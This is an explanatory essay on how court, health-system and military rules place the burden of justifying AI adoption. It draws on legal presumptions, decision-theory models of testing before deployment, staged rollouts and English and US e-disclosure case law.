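# Presumptions for and against AI adoption in the rules of courts, health systems and militaries

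## What a presumption about adoption is and where it sits in a rule

Courts, health systems and armed forces write rules about when people may use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. Many of these rules settle, before anyone proposes a particular system, whether the people who want to use AI or the people who would rather not must give reasons or evidence before they may act on their preference. This duty is the burden of justification. A presumption against adoption places the burden on those who want to use AI, and the institution does without it until someone justifies using it. A presumption for adoption places the burden on those who would rather not use AI, and the institution uses it unless someone justifies not doing so.

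Lawyers and officials disagree about which presumption is wiser. They disagree partly about values and partly about the factual question of whether the placement of the burden affects how thoroughly institutions test a system before they use it and how often they catch its faults before those spread.

### Presumptions, defaults and preferences

Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define a presumption as the status of a claim when the burden of proof rests with anyone who would reject it. They start from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, who called a presumption "a pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. He insisted that it is not an estimate of probability. A hospital can therefore presume against a product that most of its doctors expect to work well, and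 the doctors follow that presumption until someone gives a sufficient reason to drop it.

A default is the outcome when nobody acts. Every presumption includes a default, but many defaults involve no presumption. If a word processor comes with its AI assistant switched on, the assistant is the default, and a user can switch it off without giving a reason.

Whately also noticed that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to remove a restriction faces a "Presumption against every Change", but can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must prove it necessary. In an argument about AI, a nurse could oppose triage software as a change, while the vendor could oppose the approval procedure as a restriction. Whately left it to common sense to decide which presumption wins, as Godden and Walton complain, so the idea of a presumption is not enough to determine whether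 an AI rule should favor adoption.

Legal presumptions are more exact. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes them as practical instructions on how to proceed until someone meets a particular evidentiary burden. That burden varies. The U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion, or of ultimately convincing the court, stays with whoever had it originally. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, the party must produce at least enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. Otherwise, the court must treat the fact as proved. North Dakota sets a heavier burden, requiring the party to prove that the presumed fact is false. The North Dakota Courts add that "conclusive presumptions", which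 no evidence can overcome, are statements of substantive law rather than presumptions.

A policy preference has no such mechanism. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to "lean forward on adopting effective, mission-enabling AI". That instruction alone does not require an official who rejects a particular system to justify the refusal. A preference may still change behaviour, for instance through budgets or promotions, but ignoring it has no procedural consequence. The same document also contains a true presumption, which works against adoption. Agencies must treat AI in fifteen listed categories as "high-impact", and so subject it to extra checks, unless an official records in writing why a given use does not qualify. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) also contains both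 a preference and a presumption. It combines a general call to become "AI-first" with a clause giving officials seven days to justify any refusal of certain data requests.

### Five questions for reading a rule

Because exhortation and obligation so often share a page, it helps to put the same questions to every rule:

1. What triggers the duty to justify?
2. Who must justify?
3. To whom?
4. To what standard?
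5. What happens if nobody says anything?

Vought's memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency plans to use it as a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category, such as patient diagnosis or bail. An agency official who thinks the use falls outside the definition of high-impact AI must justify that view in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who must pass the determination to the White House budget office on request. The test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Without a written justification, the use counts as high-impact, and the agency must carry out the required checks or stop using the AI. Agencies must publish a summary of each determination, but officials do not have to justify it to the public, and Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights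 for the public.

The question about silence is the quickest way to tell a presumption from a preference. The standard is the part that drafters most easily leave vague, and a vague standard can make a rule ineffective whether it favors adoption or opposes it.

### From ban to mandate

Rules on adoption range from prohibition to compulsion. A ban forbids anyone to use the system, whatever their reasons. The next strictest rule requires approval before use, and this is the usual form of a presumption against adoption. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue for such a rule in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. A licence requirement makes a product or activity unlawful until its proponent proves otherwise, and they would require developers of high-risk AI to demonstrate security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before selling it. In *From Transparency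 to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) called this idea "unlawfulness by default" and observed that policymakers tended to do the reverse, presuming that firms' AI was legal and investigating only on suspicion.

A neutral rule falls between a presumption for adoption and a presumption against it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), the federal court for the Southern District of New York approved the use of software to sort documents in a lawsuit but said lawyers need not use it in every case. Under a neutral rule, the default still comes from habit, so a law firm that has always read documents by hand will keep doing so until somebody in the firm argues for a change.

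Presumptions for adoption go further than neutrality. An adopt-or-explain rule lets people refuse a technology if they give reasons. For example, under the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*, parties in certain English courts who decide against review software should explain why, particularly when they have more than 50,000 documents. A mandate requires the technology and allows few or no exceptions. In a survey of users of those courts, reported in the Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026), 67% did not support making review software or AI mandatory above a set volume of data.

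Bans and mandates resemble North Dakota's conclusive presumptions because no reason can overturn them. In practice, waivers, which are recorded decisions to excuse a system or an organisation from a requirement, make the differences between types of rule less clear. How hard it is to be excused from a rule is therefore a better guide to the rule's strength than its title is. Under Vought's memorandum, a chief AI officer may waive a safety check after finding in writing that the check would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and must recertify the waiver every year. If officials granted such waivers freely, a rule requiring approval before use would be nearly neutral. Similarly, a mandate whose administrators accept any plausible excuse is in effect an adopt-or-explain rule.

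### Products, institutions and users

A presumption can apply to whether a firm may sell a product, whether an organisation should deploy it, or whether an individual must consult or follow it. These three levels are clearest in medicine. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, divides oversight among central bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA); the hospital about to use a product; and the clinician in the room with the patient.

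These layers can leave gaps. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI medical devices, but *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that some medical AI falls outside its jurisdiction. A hospital may be the first body outside the developer to check those products, yet a systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, found that most hospitals lack adequate infrastructure for responsible deployment. If such a hospital has a presumption against adoption, it may have nobody competent to assess the justification for adopting a product. Much of the checking then falls to the clinician. Under FDA guidance, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises it, clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation and apply their own judgment.

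### A triage tool under two rules

A hypothetical hospital group runs twelve emergency departments. A vendor offers it software that reads the notes taken at reception and gives each patient a priority from one to five, a job that nurses now do. The group could adopt either of two opposite rules.

| Question | Presumption against adoption | Presumption for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A department wants to start using the tool | A department wants to stay out when the group switches the tool on |
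| Who must justify? | The doctor who wants the tool | The doctor who does not |
| To whom? | The group's safety committee | The group's safety committee |
| To what standard? | Evidence from local patients that the tool misses no more urgent cases than nurses do | Evidence from local patients that the tool misses more urgent cases than nurses do |
| What if nobody says anything? | Nurses go on sorting patients | The tool goes live in all twelve departments |

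Either doctor could meet the standard with the same study, which would run the tool in the background for some weeks, hide its scores from the nurses, and compare its performance with theirs. The rules lead to different decisions when the study is missing or inconclusive. If 200 patients are too few to show whether the tool or the nurses perform better, the presumption against adoption keeps the tool out, while the presumption for adoption lets it in.

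Neither rule guarantees that anyone runs the study. The committee could accept the vendor's brochure from an enthusiast or a one-sentence objection from a sceptic, and either way the department would learn nothing about the tool. The group could also keep the presumption for adoption but require a trial before the tool goes live. Whether a rule favours adoption and how much testing it requires are separate choices, even if one turns out to influence the other.

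The presumptions at different levels can also conflict here. Suppose the vendor needed a regulator's clearance before selling the tool, the group then chose the presumption for adoption, and a nurse who overrides a score must record a reason. The presumption is then against the software as a product, but for it in the hospital and at the nurse's desk. Changing the presumption at one level doesn't change the others, so a claim that "the rules favour AI" is unclear unless it specifies the level.

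### Depth of testing, and catching a failure before it scales

Pre-deployment testing means checking a system before its output affects real cases. Its depth depends on how many cases the testers try, how close those cases are to real use, how independent the testers are, and whether a bad result can stop deployment.

Vought's memorandum meets some of these measures better than others. Agencies must develop tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and an agency without access to a vendor's code must find another method, such as querying the system and observing its outputs. The testing clause sets no minimum number of cases. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development examines the impact assessment but has no veto. Another official reads the reviewer's comments and decides whether to accept the risk, although the agency must stop using the AI if it cannot properly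 mitigate the risk. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends that testing for hospitals come closer to real use, with evidence from settings that resemble the intended one and proof that staff can absorb the tool without creating new hazards.

The number of cases matters because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the triage tool badly misjudges one patient in 10,000, at random. A test on 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of including at least one such error, and the group would need roughly 30,000 patients for a 95% chance. If each department sees 80,000 patients a year, the tool will make about eight of these errors annually in one department and about 96 across all twelve.

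This is the argument for a staged rollout, in which the group starts with one department and expands only if the results are acceptable. Catching a failure before it scales means detecting the fault and stopping, restricting or repairing the system while it still affects a small share of the people it would eventually reach. A halt after the background study counts, and so does a halt after the first department's eight errors, provided somebody recognises them as errors. A recall from all twelve departments does not count, nor does a manager's complaint filed while the expansion continues. Useful measures are the number of people and sites affected before anyone acted, and the time between the first error and the action.

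Even deep testing before use cannot catch every fault. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank report on medical devices, calls validation before sale necessary but insufficient, because some faults appear only as the data gradually change or when something irregular happens. Late correction can also harm users. Malgieri and Pasquale say that when Italy's data protection authority prohibited the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT in 2023, many existing users suffered distress. They think the prohibitions were right, and cite the episode as a reason to demand justification earlier.

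### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show the conditions under which moving the burden should change how much people test, but not how often those conditions hold. The text of a rule shows who must justify what, but gives little evidence of whether anyone does. Experiments come closest to isolating cause and effect, because researchers can randomly assign people to justify either accepting or refusing a recommendation. However, most study individual users over short periods, and a hospital board may behave differently. Compliance records, audits and recalls come from real AI systems, but they contain only the faults that somebody noticed, and they rarely include a comparable institution under the opposite rule. Earlier technology mandates have run long enough for their failures to become visible, but they are only indirect evidence about AI, because a truck brake or a voting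 machine differs from a system whose behaviour can change with each software update.

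## What theory predicts about burdens, testing and failures

Suppose a hospital group is considering software that drafts discharge letters, the summaries sent to a patient's family doctor after a hospital stay. The software would write 10,000 letters a month and save £5 of staff time on each. It may also have a hidden fault, such as sometimes leaving a drug off the patient's medication list. The group can switch it on now, or test it first while staff keep writing the letters. The better choice depends on a few quantities, and much of the disagreement about where the burden of justification should lie is about how large they are.

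### When a test is worth the delay

Let q be the chance that the software has a hidden fault, and s the chance that a test finds it. Faulty software does an average harm h per use, over N uses a month, for the T months that pass before somebody would have found the fault anyway. A test therefore avoids an expected harm of q·s·h·N·T. It also delays the software by D months. If the software is sound, which has a probability of 1 − q, the group loses a benefit b on each use during those months. The test costs c in either case. So the group should test first if

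q·s·h·N·T > (1 − q)·b·N·D + c

Suppose a test has an 80% chance of finding the fault, takes six months and costs £100,000. Without the test, the fault would go unnoticed for a year and do an average of £50 of harm per letter.

| | 10% chance of a fault | 5% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided by testing | £480,000 | £240,000 |
| Expected benefit lost to delay | £270,000 | £285,000 |
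| Cost of the test | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Total cost of testing first | £370,000 | £385,000 |
| Better choice | Test first | Deploy now |

The answer changes when the chance of a fault is about 7.8%. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance of a hidden fault that precisely, so two sensible managers could reach opposite conclusions about the same software. If neither can persuade the other, the presumption determines the decision.

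The length of the test and the speed at which monitoring would find a fault can also change the decision. If the chance of a fault is 5%, shortening the test from six months to two cuts the cost of testing first to £195,000, which makes the test worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, monitoring that would expose the fault after three months of ordinary use cuts the harm that testing would avoid to £120,000, so the group should deploy without testing first.

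The test costs the same however many letters the software writes, so with a 10% chance of a fault, it is worth its cost only above roughly 4,800 letters a month. A small hospital acting alone would reasonably skip a test that several hospitals should run together, and each might wait for another to start. This is a reason to put the burden on the vendor or a central body rather than on each hospital.

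The rule treats a pound's worth of staff time and a pound's worth of injury to a patient as equal, even though the gains and losses fall on different people. It also assumes that the group acts on a bad result. If a manager can waive a failed test, the effective value of s falls towards zero, however good the testers are.

### How many trials a test needs

A small test can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears at random in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that affects one use in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in 300 trials and a 95% chance in 3,000.

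In the letter example, such a fault would do £50,000 of harm each time it occurred, an average of £50 a letter. At a 10% chance of a fault, a test on 300 letters would avoid at most £156,000 of expected harm. If this smaller test took as long and cost as much as the original one, testing first would cost £370,000, and the group would do better without it. If it took one month and cost £10,000, the total cost would be £55,000, and the test would be worth running. A hospital committee that demands "a test" without specifying its size could get a test that is worth running or one that is not.

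A clean result from a small test is also weak evidence. If 300 letters contain no errors, the group can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 100.

Even these figures are optimistic, because a fault can occur without anyone noticing it. A fluent letter that omits one drug looks normal until somebody compares it with the patient's record. Faults may also cluster. If the software omits drugs only when it reads records from one hospital's older computer system, 3,000 letters from other hospitals will not reveal the fault.

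### Who can produce the evidence

The burden of justification matters because the people who know most about a system often want to sell it or use it, and much of the harm from a fault falls on others. It would hardly matter if one person knew all these quantities and bore all the consequences, because that person would calculate the best choice and make it.

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described how lawmakers can draw out private knowledge by choosing a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal something to escape it. They called this a penalty default, and lawyers also call it an information-forcing default. Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft. The court held that the carrier did not owe the miller's lost profits, because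 the miller had not told the carrier about the special circumstances. The rule gives a customer with an unusually valuable delivery a reason to say so in advance.

A presumption against adoption can work in the same way. The vendor of the letter software has the system, its own test results and fault reports from other customers. The hospital managers who want the software control the patient records that could be used to test it. A doctor who would rather not use it usually has none of these. Keeping the software out until someone justifies it therefore gives the vendor and the managers a reason to produce evidence. If the doctor has to justify a refusal instead, the burden falls on the person least able to produce evidence, and the vendor can make the sale without publishing anything.

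The vendor and managers also have weaker reasons to test than society does. Suppose the hospital group bears only a fifth of the harm from a faulty letter, because patients and family doctors bear the rest. At a 10% chance of a fault, a test then saves the group £96,000 but costs it £370,000, so the group will deploy without testing, even though testing is better for society as a whole. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds a similar gap in a formal model of AI developers. The developers count only the part of the outside harm that they bear and are more optimistic than the rest of society, so they release systems that a planner would first try on a limited group.

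However, a burden on the vendor will not always produce evidence. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Investigating more makes the firm more likely to learn how harmful the product would be, but less likely to succeed in developing it. After the launch, a regulator can investigate, ban the product, or allow it. It can fine the firm only with proof of harm, but may be able to ban the product without proof.

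If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, the firm does not investigate, because evidence could only bring a fine. If the regulator would ban it, the firm has a reason to look for evidence that could save the product, but only if the fine for the harm it finds would leave it some profit. A burden of proof therefore encourages testing only if the product is banned without evidence and the firm can still profit after meeting the burden. A standard that no vendor could afford to meet would keep the software out without producing any evidence about it.

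Figueroa and colleagues would assign investigation to whoever can do it most cheaply, which is not always the firm. In aerospace, they would rely mainly on regulators, because investigation diverts scarce capital and talent and regulators know how to assess harm. In digital platforms, where the reverse holds, they would rely mainly on firms. Their results fit products that are hard to modify after a harm is identified. Vendors can often repair software, which weakens the threat of a permanent ban and makes any evidence the vendor produces go out of date sooner.

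People who refuse to adopt a tool also have useful knowledge. A ward manager may know that her hospital's drug records are always a day out of date, which would make the letter software unreliable there even if it worked well elsewhere. Under a presumption against adoption, she might never mention this, because the hospital wouldn't adopt the software anyway. An adopt-or-explain rule gives her a reason to write it down. But if explaining takes her ten hours and adopting takes none, she may adopt the software without reporting the problem.

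Putting the burden of proof on adopters should produce more evidence before use, but the quality of that evidence depends on who runs the tests and who reviews the results. A vendor who must show that its software is safe has an incentive to choose easy cases and to stop testing while the results look good.

### The argument over precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known argument against placing the burden of proof on adopters. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulation of a risky activity even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and puts the burden of proof on those who create the risk. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) rejects this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every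 option. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein grants that precaution resembles insurance and can direct attention to neglected problems, but he maintains his objection.

The objection applies easily to hospitals. Tired doctors also leave drugs off discharge letters, and a letter that arrives three weeks late can harm a patient just as a wrong one can. A committee that requires proof that the software is safe, but no similar proof for the doctors' work, is assuming that the existing practice is safe.

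Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default. Under what he calls permissionless innovation, people may try new technologies unless someone makes a good case for stopping them. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he complains that nearly all versions of the precautionary principle treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". He is concerned with the right-hand side of the decision rule, the benefits lost to delay, which would have gone to people who never learn what they missed.

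The classic evidence for that concern comes from drug approval. In 1962 the US Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, in addition to proof that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this requirement had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving the drugs that reached patients. Critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. The FDA's review of older drugs also found that many did not work, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. This finding bears on the burden of justification because years of ordinary use had not produced the evidence that a requirement of proof did.

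The same fear applies to liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it occurs. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The drop suggests that firms respond even to the prospect of a burden, though fewer patents need not mean worse health.

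In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies directly to Sunstein that the principle neither requires the elimination of all risk nor ignores trade-offs. He argues that shifting the burden of proof makes firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs. This answers the charge of paralysis well, since a vendor can meet the burden of proof and a committee can then approve the product. It answers the complaint about existing practice less well, because that requires a comparative standard. To test doctors as well as the software, a committee has to ask whether the software leaves out more drugs than doctors do, not just whether it ever leaves one out.

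Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, goes further and argues that the two camps are compatible in their weaker forms, provided that regulators count the harm of wrongly blocking a good innovation as well as the harm of wrongly admitting a bad one. The decision rule counts both, but people who accept it can still put very different numbers into it, so the compromise settles less than one would hope.

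Sometimes they can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein, quoted in The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty*, names AI as a possible example. People may then favor the option with the least bad worst case, but he warns that eliminating the worst case may itself impose serious risks or sacrifice very large benefits. If q is unknown in this sense, the rule gives no answer, and the presumption takes the place of the missing probability.

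Malgieri and Pasquale argue for licensing high-risk AI mostly on the grounds that, in effect, T is long and h is large or irreversible. They argue that most abuses involving opaque systems stay hidden, that developers often have far more resources than the authorities supervising them, and that lawsuits take years to establish a precedent. Firms treat small fines as a cost of doing business. They add that some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right, and that a late ban can itself hurt users, as with Replika in Italy.

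These advocates of licensing expect opponents to say that it would be unworkable and would crush small firms. They propose starting with the largest companies and the most troubling uses, perhaps once a system affects more than a million people. They admit that size is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up can sell software that grades students or classifies people by their biometric data. They therefore want lighter duties for small firms rather than exemptions.

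A harder objection is that the licensing body may not be competent. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the standards bodies central to the EU's AI law are not equipped to judge questions of civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that these bodies would need investment and new powers, and suggest that licence fees could help pay for regulators. But they would use the existing bodies until something better exists. Under the decision rule, this is risky, because an examiner who cannot recognise a fault imposes the whole delay and finds very little. The licence may then reassure buyers who would otherwise have run their own tests.

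Both camps could accept that the answer varies from case to case. They disagree mainly about what happens after deployment. Thierer's default works well if faults become apparent quickly and people can repair the damage. Otherwise, a licence makes more sense.

### Whether early use is the best test

Some people reject the choice between testing a system and using it, because they think use is the only worthwhile test. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that he believes AI's risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

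Gans models this argument over two periods. A planner who does not know whether AI is harmful decides how widely to adopt it in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of receiving a warning before the second period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI also does damage of 4, and second-period results count nine-tenths as much as first-period results. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. But at a chance of 30%, full adoption loses an expected 0.2 in the first period, reveals whether AI is harmful, and brings an expected 0.63 in the second. The planner should therefore adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful, and this holds up to a chance of about 39%.

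The conclusion assumes that the planner can withdraw AI after a warning and that only real use will produce a warning. Gans compares what happens when each assumption fails. The table shows how the possibility of learning should change the initial pace of adoption. Optimists here are planners who expect AI to do more good than harm.

| | Only real use reveals harm | Study without real use reveals harm |
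|---|---|---|
| Planner can reverse adoption | Adopt faster | No change |
| Planner cannot reverse adoption | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make the assumptions least favourable to early use. In their model, the planner learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, however few people use the technology, and some industries that adopt it cannot go back. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and begin where a disaster would do least damage. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. For example, if the initial probability of a disaster is 10%, and a disaster that is going to happen arrives at a rate of 20% a year, five years without one lower the probability to about 4%. They also find that a faster-improving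 technology can justify slower adoption if its potential for harm grows along with its abilities.

They separated learning from use for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for a fault that testers can reproduce on old records, but less plausible for changes in how people behave. Doctors might read discharge letters less carefully once software writes them, and no test on old records would show it. Gans makes a similar point about social media algorithms, whose broader effects on behaviour may appear only after deployment.

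Early use can reveal things that a laboratory cannot, but that doesn't mean everyone should start at once. Gans assumes that the chance of a warning rises in proportion to the number of users, which holds only for very rare faults. Over three months, the letter software would write 30,000 letters across the whole group, or 3,000 in a pilot a tenth of the size. A fault that affects one letter in a million has a 3% chance of appearing in full use and a 0.3% chance in the pilot. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 is almost certain to appear in full use, but already has a 95% chance of appearing in the pilot. If the faulty software does an average of £50 of harm per letter, full use would do £1.5 million of harm, ten times the pilot's £150,000, and raise the chance of seeing the more common fault by only five percentage points.

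Guerreiro and colleagues include these diminishing returns in their model and find that a staged rollout is the best policy. The regulator allows immediate release when uncertainty about outside harm is low. Otherwise, the developer may release the system only to a limited number of users, and the regulator then approves or withdraws it based on the results. They note that more than 50 financial regulators have set up similar schemes, known as sandboxes, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. They also cite Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks before a wider release. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper article by Gans, similarly recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

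A staged rollout makes the argument for early use sound only if somebody looks for errors. If a fault in the software affects one letter in 1,000 and staff recognise only one in 50 of those errors, a pilot of 1,000 letters a month will produce a recognised error about once every four years. Three months without complaints would therefore be almost no evidence that the fault is absent, whereas a clerk who compared every letter with the patient's record would probably find it in that time. The pilot must also include the kinds of patients and computer systems that the software will meet later, and its expansion must depend on the results rather than a fixed date.

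The group must also be able to return to its old process. If it dismisses the staff who used to write the letters, or signs a five-year contract before the pilot starts, it has already made the decision. When a release is wholly irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should either allow it or forbid it, because the regulator can't act on later results. When withdrawal is possible but expensive, *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) shows that a regulator may sometimes do better to promise not to reopen its decision. A hospital would be uncomfortable making that promise about software that its vendor keeps updating.

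Faults that are very rare, or that emerge only when almost everyone uses a system, will get through any pilot. An institution therefore needs to monitor the system after the rollout is complete and have the power to withdraw it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, model costly experiments before adoption and further learning after it. They conclude that where regulators require prior authorisation, the standard should be lenient. This fits Figueroa and colleagues' finding that too heavy a burden discourages investigation, but a lenient standard is reassuring only if someone is prepared to withdraw a product later.

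### Predictions

These arguments lead to several expectations that evidence from real institutions could contradict:

1. **Evidence before use.** Institutions that place the burden on adopters should hold more test results before a system goes live than institutions that place it on refusers. Refusers should seldom produce tests of their own. If a court presumes that a computer works, for instance, a party with no access to the computer should rarely manage to prove otherwise. Equally thorough testing under both presumptions would count heavily against the information-forcing argument.

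2. **Depth of testing.** The placement of the burden should have little effect on depth if the standard is vague or waivers are easy to get. Adopters will then submit whatever is cheapest, such as a vendor's summary or a trial on a few hundred convenient cases.

3. **Impossible standards.** A burden that adopters cannot afford to meet should lead them to abandon systems, or to use them without permission, rather than to test them more.

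4. **Individual users.** People who must justify refusing a recommendation should accept more recommendations, bad ones included. People who must justify accepting one should reject more, including some good ones. Which group makes fewer mistakes should depend on how often the system is right and how well its users can tell.

5. **Speed of discovery.** Under a presumption for adoption, institutions should catch conspicuous faults quickly and quiet ones late. Recalls of AI medical devices should be more common among products that reached the market with little testing on patients.

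6. **Spread.** A rule that makes everyone adopt by the same date should allow faults to reach more people before anyone acts, whether it concerns truck brakes or software. A staged rollout should reduce that number under either presumption, provided that someone has the authority to stop it.

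## What court rules say

Court rules seldom require anyone to justify refusing software. One exception is a rule on disclosure in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, which hear large commercial disputes. In disclosure, each side searches its own files and hands over the relevant documents, including those that damage its case. The files can include millions of emails, and a lawyer who reads 50 documents an hour needs 1,000 hours to read 50,000.

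### How review software works

Technology-assisted review reduces this reading. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. The software finds patterns of words that separate the two groups and uses them to score every other document. The lawyers then read the highest-scoring documents and feed their decisions back into the software, which improves the scores. They repeat this until nearly all the highest-scoring documents left are irrelevant, and leave the rest unread.

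Lawyers judge a review mainly by recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds. Nobody has read the discarded documents, so lawyers have to estimate recall by counting the relevant ones in a random sample of the discards and scaling up. Suppose a review finds 9,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. If a sample of 1,000 discards contains ten relevant documents, all the discards together probably contain about 1,000, and recall is about 90%.

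Older methods also miss documents, though lawyers seldom measure how many. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searches on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers in charge believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. If a court required proof of accuracy only from users of new software, an error of that size in the old method could go unnoticed.

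### A duty to explain a refusal

*Practice Direction 57AD*, published by the Ministry of Justice, has governed disclosure in these courts since October 2022. Lawyers must cooperate to make disclosure reliable and efficient, "including through the use of technology". If a case requires searches, the two sides must discuss review software and try to agree how to use it. They record their plans in the Disclosure Review Document, a joint form they file before the hearing at which a judge plans the case.

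This form contains the adopt-or-explain rule, under which a party that considers review software and decides against it must explain why to the other side and the court. The rule is strongest when there are more than 50,000 documents or when people would have to read a large volume by hand. The explanation doesn't have to meet any standard, so a party could write that the software would cost more than it saved without giving any figures.

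Leaving the box empty does not make the software compulsory. But if a party fails to engage with the form, its opponent can ask the court for an order. The judge may dismiss an application for wider disclosure, or postpone the hearing and make the uncooperative party pay. The judge may also require particular software. The presumption for adoption therefore has some force, but a party can answer it just by giving reasons.

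The practice direction states that "there is no presumption that a party is entitled to" disclosure based on searches, and whoever requests it must show that it is reasonable and proportionate. It sets no similarly exact standard for refusing to use software.

The rules place most of the duty to check on parties that use software. These parties should try to agree on their methods with the other side and keep a record of each stage so they can explain it to the court later. A judge can order them to sample their data. But the rules set no minimum recall or sample size and do not require an independent tester. They also do not specifically require a party that reads everything by hand to measure how much its readers miss.

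### When a court distrusted the software's users

*Triumph Controls v Primus International Holding* (2018), which the High Court decided under older disclosure rules, shows how a judge can enforce the duties of a party that uses software. The case was a $65 million claim over the sale of an aerospace business. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the two sides had agreed on keywords that matched 450,000 of the claimants' documents. The claimants reviewed about 230,000 of these by hand, with help from software. They sampled 1% of the other 220,000, estimated that 0.38% were relevant, and left the rest unread.

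The sample looked reassuring. It implied about eight relevant documents among 2,200, or roughly 840 in the whole pile. The reviews had identified 19,500 documents for disclosure, so recall would have been about 96%. Even allowing for chance, the pile should have contained no more than about 1,600 relevant documents.

But the claimants later disclosed another 3,000 documents, including 2,000 that contained the agreed keywords and should have been found in the original review. Those 2,000 may have been in the unread pile, in which case the sample was badly wrong, or people may have read them and failed to see that they were relevant. A sample of the unread pile would not detect the second kind of error.

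The judge, Mr Justice Coulson, found the process neither transparent nor independently verifiable. The claimants had said they would go through every keyword match by hand, but then used the software without consulting the defendants. They never explained how they had set it up or run the sample. Ten paralegals and four associates had taken part, although the court in *Pyrrho v MWB*, the first English decision to approve such software, had recommended in 2016 that one senior lawyer train it. Coulson conceded that this might be "a counsel of perfection", but thought the software might have learned less well with so many people involved. He ordered the claimants to read 55,000 of the unread documents and report back in three weeks.

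Coulson was more lenient about another of the claimants' shortcuts. They had searched only about a third of the folders on a shared drive of 20 million documents, but had made this clear in their original list of documents. The defendants complained late and could not point to an obviously relevant folder they had missed, so he refused to order more searches. HSF Kramer doubts that the technical flaws in the software review would have led to an order if the claimants had been open about the review.

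The opposing party did much of the independent checking in this case. It had money at stake, which gave it a reason to look for missing documents, and it could ask a judge to act on what it found. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has no such opponent, so a duty to keep records may achieve less there than in a lawsuit.

### The American refusal to compel

US federal courts have declined to make parties use technology-assisted review software. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a woman suing the city for employment discrimination wanted it to use the software instead of keyword searches. Judge Andrew Peck, who had approved such software in *Da Silva Moore*, agreed that it was generally cheaper and better but refused to force it on the city. He reasoned that a party holding documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them, and that its search has to be reasonable rather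 than the best available. He added that refusing the software might one day be unreasonable. Later that year, a federal court in California likewise declined to force the software on Pfizer in litigation over Viagra.

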